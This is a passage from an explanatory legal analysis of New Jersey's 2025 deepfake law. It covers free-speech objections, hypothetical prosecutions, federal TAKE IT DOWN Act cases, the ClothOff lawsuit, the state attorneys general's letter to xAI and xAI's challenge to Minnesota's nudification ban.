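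There is also no sign that Platkin's office drafted the bill or testified on it. In the state library's legislative history, he appears only in the announcement of the signing. The committee statements do not name witnesses, however, so his staff could have taken part. The Legislature's analysts expected the Department of Law and Public Safety, which Platkin led, to prosecute additional cases, but the executive branch did not answer their request for a cost estimate. An earlier proposal would have given him a larger role. *Package of deepfake regulations gets first legislative hearing* (Fox, 2023) reports that an Assembly committee approved a $2 million deepfake unit in the attorney general's office in June 2023, after sponsors first sought $10 million. The 2025 act does not create or fund such a unit.

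### The First Amendment objections

Most of the published free-speech criticism concerns similar bills. In 2019 the California Senate approved a bill to let candidates sue over unlabeled deepfakes near an election, despite objections from civil liberties groups (Courthouse News Service, *California Senate Approves Anti-Deepfake Bill Despite Free Speech Concerns*, 2019).

New Jersey legislators had much the same argument in January 2021, over a bill against deceptive videos of candidates and another that required labels on deepfakes. BettyLou DeCroce, a Republican assemblywoman, said the election bill was in "direct conflict with the First Amendment" and that the American Civil Liberties Union had raised alarms about such measures elsewhere, New Jersey 101.5 reported. She said she had faced unfair advertisements herself and thought candidates and voters should sort them out. Raj Mukherji,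 a Democrat, replied that a rough campaign was different from a fraudulent video that looks genuine. The New Jersey Press Association opposed both bills because it thought compulsory labels would interfere with editors' judgment. The election bill later died, according to LegiScan's *NJ A4985*.

In 2023 two Republicans raised similar concerns and abstained on a bill that more closely resembled the 2025 act. The bill made it a crime to use deepfakes to help commit offenses such as extortion. Bob Auth worried about passing a law that the courts would strike down. Vicky Flynn was uncomfortable with letting the government decide "what speech is deepfake and what's not".

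Supporters of the 2025 act can reply that the prosecution has to connect the fake to an offense that would be illegal anyway, so the act does not punish falsehood alone. Nobody has a right to extort money with a genuine photograph, and it is hard to see why the First Amendment should protect someone who does it with a fake one. This is a good answer for extortion, fraud and theft, and it is why the act is easier to defend than a ban on misleading videos.

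That argument is less convincing when the underlying offense consists mostly of speech. Harassment is ordinarily a minor offense in New Jersey, and a charge can depend on little more than a hurtful message and the sender's motive. The act makes harassment with a deepfake a third-degree crime, so uncertainty about what counts as harassment matters much more. An angry resident who sends a town official a realistic fake video of that official might mean to mock him or to torment him. The satire exemption protects the resident only if a reasonable viewer would recognize the video as satire.

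The fourth-degree offense is even more vulnerable. Someone might share a fake recording of a mayor, believing it exposes corruption but suspecting it isn't genuine. If an extortionist made the recording, that person could be guilty without wanting to further any crime. Prosecutors would still have to prove recklessness, and Murphy's changes make that harder than under the original bill. But the claim that the act punishes only people who use deepfakes to commit crimes is not quite true of this offense.

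The law also only partly resolves the press association's concern. A news organization using the news exemption must still label a deepfake it knows is deceptive. Legislators dropped a proposal to require warnings on material that might be fake, which would have been a greater burden during breaking news.

### Example: a 15-year-old makes a fake nude of a classmate

If a 15-year-old boy makes a realistic fake nude of a girl in his class, as happened at Westfield, his intent and what he does next determine whether he breaks the 2025 law.

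If he keeps the picture to himself, the case against him is weak, because curiosity is not a crime and he has not disclosed anything. Prosecutors could argue that he made it in order to possess child sexual abuse material, with child endangerment as the underlying offense, but lawyers disagreed after Westfield about whether existing law covered fabricated pictures. The case would be much stronger if messages on his phone showed that he made the picture to torment her, even if he had not yet sent it.

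If the boy sends the picture to friends, prosecutors have more offenses to rely on. They might use child endangerment again, if its ban on distributing sexual images of children covers the picture, or invasion of privacy, which is in the chapter on sexual offenses. For harassment or cyber-harassment, they would have to show that he meant to harass the girl, which is harder if he hoped she would never find out. A friend who forwards the picture could commit the fourth-degree crime, but only if the boy had a criminal purpose when he made it. If he made it out of curiosity and decided to share it a week later, he did not create it in violation of the act, so the friend would not be guilty of that crime.

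Sending the picture to the girl to humiliate her is the clearest violation. Harassment or cyber-harassment fits best as the underlying offense, and the message is evidence of the sender's purpose. If he also made the picture to humiliate her, he may have committed two third-degree crimes, one by creating it and another by sending it.

He would still be unlikely to face the adult penalties. New Jersey generally treats offenses by a 15-year-old as juvenile delinquency and sends them to family court. Judges there put more weight on rehabilitation and do not impose adult prison terms. The act has no separate provisions for juveniles. Its rules on merging and consecutive sentences refer to a "conviction", and a finding of delinquency is not a criminal conviction, so it is uncertain how far they would affect him. The girl could sue him in any of these situations if she could prove that he violated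 the act and she suffered an injury.

A law aimed directly at sexual deepfakes would avoid some of these difficulties, because prosecutors would not need to find another offense to charge. On March 4, 2024, the Assembly's science committee approved such a bill by 7 votes to 0 and the broader deepfake bill by 5 to 2, according to LegiScan. The narrower bill was still before the Judiciary Committee in mid-2024.

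### Example: a fake video of a candidate

Suppose a volunteer for a mayoral candidate makes a convincing fake video in which the candidate's opponent promises to close the town's firehouse. He posts it two days before the election, but doesn't ask for money, threaten anyone or give false instructions about voting. Thousands of people believe the video, and the opponent loses.

The volunteer has not broken the 2025 law unless prosecutors can find another offense that the video was meant to further. Yet the Legislature's findings mention "false, misleading, and misattributed political advertising" as a misuse of deepfakes. The opponent could still sue for defamation, since the act preserves older remedies, but a judgment would come long after the election.

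A separate bill would have made it a crime to disclose certain deceptive media within 90 days of an election. The Assembly passed it on June 28, 2024, the same day as the broader bill, but it died on January 12, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NJ A2818*. Sponsors introduced a successor the next day. As summarized in BillTrack50's *NJ S2129*, it would apply to people who knowingly or recklessly distribute a deepfake with the intent to deceive voters about a candidate, a ballot question or the election. A first offense would be a fourth-degree crime, and voters and candidates could ask a court to stop the video from spreading.

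The advocacy group Public Citizen argues in its *Tracker* of state legislation that such laws are needed because there isn't enough time to debunk a fake released late in a campaign. DeCroce's answer, that candidates should respond for themselves, works much less well on the last weekend before an election.

But a ban on election deepfakes is much harder to defend in court. In August 2025 a federal court ruled against California's election deepfake law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The ruling does not bind New Jersey's courts, and it concerned a law aimed at election content, whereas New Jersey's 2025 act depends on an underlying offense. The proposed New Jersey election law would not, so its sponsors would have to rely on the requirement that a person intended to deceive voters, and persuade a court that the government may punish a political lie because the fake is convincing.

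## Who has been held to account since the law passed

New Jersey's 2025 law applies to individuals who make or share deepfakes to further an offense, but not to most of the companies whose tools they use. Prosecutors have since charged several New Jersey residents over sexual deepfakes, mostly under other laws. There is no known conviction under the 2025 law, and no New Jersey victim is known to have won a judgment against the maker of a deepfake tool.

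### The argument over company liability

One argument for punishing only the individual is that a teenager who uploads a classmate's photograph knows who the classmate is and that she has not agreed, while the company that runs the software usually knows neither. General image models also have many lawful uses, and a company facing a large penalty for every misuse might block far more than it needs to.

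Action against one company may also achieve little while other tools are available. An Ohio man who pleaded guilty to publishing sexual deepfakes and other crimes had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*. According to an interview in the Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026), restricting Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, would make such images harder to produce but not impossible, because people with some knowledge of computing can train an ordinary model on pornography.

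Making deepfakes harder to produce would still matter a lot in schools, because few 15-year-olds will train their own model. With one change to its software, a company can prevent thousands of pictures that the police would otherwise have to investigate one phone at a time. Dave Sunday, Pennsylvania's attorney general, said of AI companies, "you shouldn't wait for a car crash to put up guardrails".

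Some evidence suggests that safeguards work and that companies have a commercial reason to drop them. WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* describes a suit by five women and girls against xAI and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022 Stability AI said it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for the generator's second version, and some users complained of censorship. Researchers later found that the second version was much less popular than those before and after it, and that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of sexual content. Annika Martin, the plaintiffs' lawyer, says the company removed the safeguards for profit. Stability AI did not respond to a request for comment. If she is right, companies that adopt safeguards voluntarily will tend to lose customers to less careful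 competitors, which is a good reason for a legal duty that applies to all of them.

Such a duty makes most sense for nudify apps, which have little other use, and for services like Grok that a company runs on its own computers, where it can see and refuse requests. It is harder to justify for models that people download, because users can remove the restrictions and the company generally cannot see what they do.

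### Charges under state law

In April 2026 a 17-year-old boy faced charges over explicit AI-made pictures of classmates in Montgomery Township (Eustice, *Teen charged in Montgomery Township AI deepfake case involving classmates*, 2026). Officials say someone made the pictures outside school from photographs of students at the high school. They came to light after a tip to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that receives reports of suspected abuse from internet companies. It is unclear which office is prosecuting the boy, and no outcome is known.

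The Montgomery allegations resemble those at Westfield, but in Montgomery investigators had an outside tip to start from. The reported charges are for child sexual abuse material offenses, not violating the 2025 law. That supports the lawyers who said after Westfield that prosecutors could already act against fake nudes of children, although a court could still disagree.

Chris Tully, a Democratic assemblyman, has proposed a unit in the attorney general's department to help local police investigate deepfake cases. An Assembly committee approved a similar idea in 2023. A unit like this may help victims more than creating another criminal offense would, since police lacked evidence in the Westfield case.

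The only known charge that appears to use the 2025 law comes from Bergen County. The county prosecutor's cyber crimes unit arrested a 50-year-old Wyckoff man on July 14, 2026, after a weeks-long investigation, according to *NJ man charged with creating AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (Callahan, 2026). Prosecutors allege that he created and distributed a computer-generated video of child sexual abuse, and that he secretly photographed and recorded an adult who was undressing. They charged him with distributing and possessing child sexual abuse material, invasion of privacy, and "creation of deceptive visual media", a charge that closely follows the wording of the 2025 law. The charges are still allegations, and on July 24 a Superior Court judge ordered him held until trial.

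This case is unlikely to settle much about the law. Distributing child sexual abuse material is already a serious crime, so prosecutors have an obvious underlying offense and avoid the difficulties that a schoolboy's motives or a political video would raise. It is unclear whether the video shows a real child or an invented one. If the child is invented, the defense could argue that the video does not depict anyone the law protects, though the other charges would not necessarily depend on that question.

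Platkin's office is not known to have brought any case under the law in the roughly nine months he remained attorney general after Murphy signed it. This is not strong evidence of neglect, because county prosecutors handle most criminal cases and cases against juveniles are mostly confidential. No civil suit under the law is known either.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act adds

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish a sexually explicit deepfake of an identifiable adult without that person's consent, and it does not require an underlying offense. According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the picture must not be a matter of public concern, and the person who posts it must either intend harm or cause it. Someone who posts a fake nude of a colleague as a joke could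 therefore be guilty under federal law, even if New Jersey prosecutors could not prove a purpose to harass her. The federal law does not cover someone who makes such a picture but never publishes it, while New Jersey's law can if the person made it to further an offense.

In May 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn used the act to charge a 51-year-old man from Hasbrouck Heights, New Jersey, and, in a separate complaint, a 20-year-old Texan. The Justice Department alleges in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* that the New Jersey man published at least 360 albums of deepfake pornography showing about 90 women, which people viewed millions of times. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026), gives the number of albums as at least 240. The women include politicians, musicians and singers. The New Jersey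 man faces up to two years in prison if convicted, and no verdict or plea is known.

Prosecutors can also act against the websites. In June 2026 the U.S. attorney for New Jersey announced the first seizure of domains under the act, taking CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. Italian police had alerted American investigators, who shared evidence with the French authorities, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice.

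Seizing a domain takes a site offline without first bringing its operator to an American court. The operator may be able to reopen under another name, though, so the arrest in Nice probably matters more in the long run. Later in 2026, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, also seized deepfake websites that imitated celebrities, according to CBS News' *Manhattan district attorney announces AI crackdown with seizure of deepfake websites*. Local prosecutors can therefore use this method too. The two New Jersey domains published finished pictures, however, so seizing them did not remove anyone's access to a nudify app.

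Since May 2026 the act has also required online platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. They must remove duplicates as well, according to the Justice Department's *New York man faces federal cyberstalking charge after posting AI-generated nude images* (2026). Victims can complain to the Federal Trade Commission about a platform that ignores a valid request or has no process for making one.

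The removal duty is especially useful when nobody knows who made a picture, because the victim does not have to identify a culprit or wait for a trial. But she has to know where the picture is, so the duty might have done little for the girls at Westfield, who had not seen the pictures that boys allegedly shared in a Snapchat group. The duty also begins only after publication and does not require the maker of a nudify app to stop producing the images.

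### The suit against ClothOff

In October 2025 a 17-year-old from Union County sued the company behind ClothOff in federal court in New Jersey. She says a classmate used the app in 2023 to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a fake nude. Her lawyers are a Yale Law School clinic and Shane Vogt, who was also the lawyer in the 2024 suit against a classmate.

Her main complaint is that ClothOff offers to make almost anyone appear nude without the safeguards needed to prevent child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual images, according to Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (2025). Vogt told Indicator that one ground for suing the company is product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective or dangerous products. The 2025 law would have been little help to the plaintiff because legislators passed it after the picture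 was made and its civil remedy does not apply to companies.

ClothOff says it is "technically impossible" to use its service to make child sexual abuse material and that it blocks images of minors and of people who have not consented. It also compares the criticism to the early reaction to Photoshop. That comparison is unconvincing because Photoshop is a general editing program, whereas ClothOff has advertised that it can "undress anyone" and lets customers pay for pornographic poses. It is also unclear how software could tell from a photograph whether the person in it had consented. According to the lawsuit, people used ClothOff in 2023 to make sexual images of 21 girls in Spain, aged 11 to 17. ClothOff may have added protections since then, but they would not rebut a claim about what it allowed in 2023.

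The practical obstacles are greater than the legal ones. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the two people the suit names as ClothOff's developers apparently live in Minsk, Belarus. A lawsuit ordinarily cannot proceed until the plaintiff formally delivers the complaint to the defendants, a step called service. Even if she does, they may not appear. A judge could then rule against them by default, but the plaintiff would still have to collect the money. She would also lose much of the chance to learn how the business works, including whether other nudify apps run on ClothOff's software, as her complaint alleges.

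She wants the court to order the site taken offline and its content erased. A default judgment might help if American companies that serve ClothOff were willing to act on it. The case was still in progress in 2026, according to New Jersey 101.5, and no ruling on its merits is known.

Public officials can also bring such cases. San Francisco's city attorney had already sued over 16 websites that make deepfake nudes. Platkin is not known to have filed a similar suit, although he thought existing consumer protection laws could apply to AI companies. ClothOff's promise that its service cannot be used on minors looks like the kind of safety claim those laws are meant to address.

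Apple and Google are much easier to reach than a company in the British Virgin Islands. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*, published in October 2026, describes test accounts set up for a 13-year-old boy. The accounts had access to 135 nudify apps and could download dozens of them, whether or not parental controls were on. Apps that Apple and Google had since removed from their stores kept working on the test phones. The report puts total downloads of the apps at 5.5 billion, but that is a poor measure of abuse, because a person may download an app that can undress people for some other purpose. The account tests are more telling because they show that a child could still get nudify apps, which both companies prohibit, more than a year after Platkin and other attorneys general had written to the companies about payments to the apps' makers.

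### The letter to xAI

From late 2025 into early 2026, people used xAI's tools to make large numbers of pictures of women and children in bikinis or less. Many did so by asking Grok to alter photographs on X, xAI's social network. On January 23, 2026, attorneys general from 35 states and territories sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop this. Jennifer Davenport, Platkin's successor and then the acting attorney general, signed for New Jersey. Edwards reports in *Davenport joins bipartisan coalition pressing xAI* that she called the spread of such images "frankly sickening".

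The attorneys general wanted xAI to explain how it would make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images, eliminate those it had already made, act against the users responsible and let people on X stop Grok from editing their content. They also objected to merely putting the feature behind a paywall. Their tone was harsher than in the August 2025 letters that Platkin co-sponsored. They said Grok's ability to make these images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", and that its output might violate civil and criminal laws.

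How much the letter achieved is unclear. Some of the signers had met with xAI beforehand, and the company had already taken limited measures that appeared to have reduced the number of images, according to *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI Demanding Change* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, 2026). Several foreign governments were also pressuring xAI through investigations and temporary bans. When NPR later asked chatbots to "put her in a bikini", Google's and OpenAI's refused, while a free version of Grok returned an error. The refusals show that large companies can block an obvious request, but the error is weaker evidence because it might have been a technical fault.

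xAI says its image generator has "rigorous protections" against sexualized pictures of real people, and it has begun suing users who allegedly evade them. That fits the view that the user is the wrongdoer. But the police may need the company's help to find that user. In the class action against xAI, a Wyoming woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her as a child. She says xAI sent only one report about it to the national center, without the images, and did not provide his IP address, which can help identify an internet user, even after officials asked for it several times. xAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment. If the allegation is true, the company made it harder to punish the very person who, on xAI's own view, was responsible.

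### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's law

Minnesota has gone much further than New Jersey in holding the makers of deepfake tools responsible. A Minnesota law that took effect on August 1, 2026, bars operators of websites and software from letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original did not show. Companies can face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue.

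The company can be liable without knowing what a user is doing. xAI describes this as strict liability, in which a company is responsible as soon as a user creates a prohibited image, as Constantin reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). Victims therefore do not have to prove what happened inside the company, but one determined user could expose it to a heavy penalty even if its safeguards stopped almost everybody else.

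xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment because it is an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". A law is overbroad if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech along with what the state may forbid, and courts are generally suspicious of laws that single out speech for its content. xAI also told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota for fear of fines. That helps its argument, because the people who lose those features would include many who never meant to undress anyone.

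Minnesota responds that its law is narrowly tailored, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). The state says it acted because products like Grok's image generator were producing a "staggering" amount of child sexual abuse material. It has asked the court to dismiss xAI's suit, arguing that the company lacks standing, or the right to sue, and that the law is constitutional.

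On August 18 the U.S. Justice Department filed a statement in the case. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but argued that Minnesota's rules go further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. That spring the department had used the TAKE IT DOWN Act against people and websites that published deepfakes. Its filing suggests it was much less comfortable with making toolmakers liable.

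Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's anti-nudification law on September 4. He wrote of the "undisputed harm" from nudification technology, as quoted in MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later. He relied mainly on the fact that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. The company also had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

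xAI appealed the same day, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold during the appeal, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The order is a setback for Minnesota, but neither court has decided whether a state may hold a company liable for the fake nudes its users make.

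An Eighth Circuit decision would not bind New Jersey courts, but the state's legislators would probably study it before writing a similar law. If xAI wins because the law it is challenging imposes strict liability, a state could still try penalizing only companies that fail to take reasonable precautions. New Jersey legislators considered a similar condition for AI developers in 2024 but dropped it.
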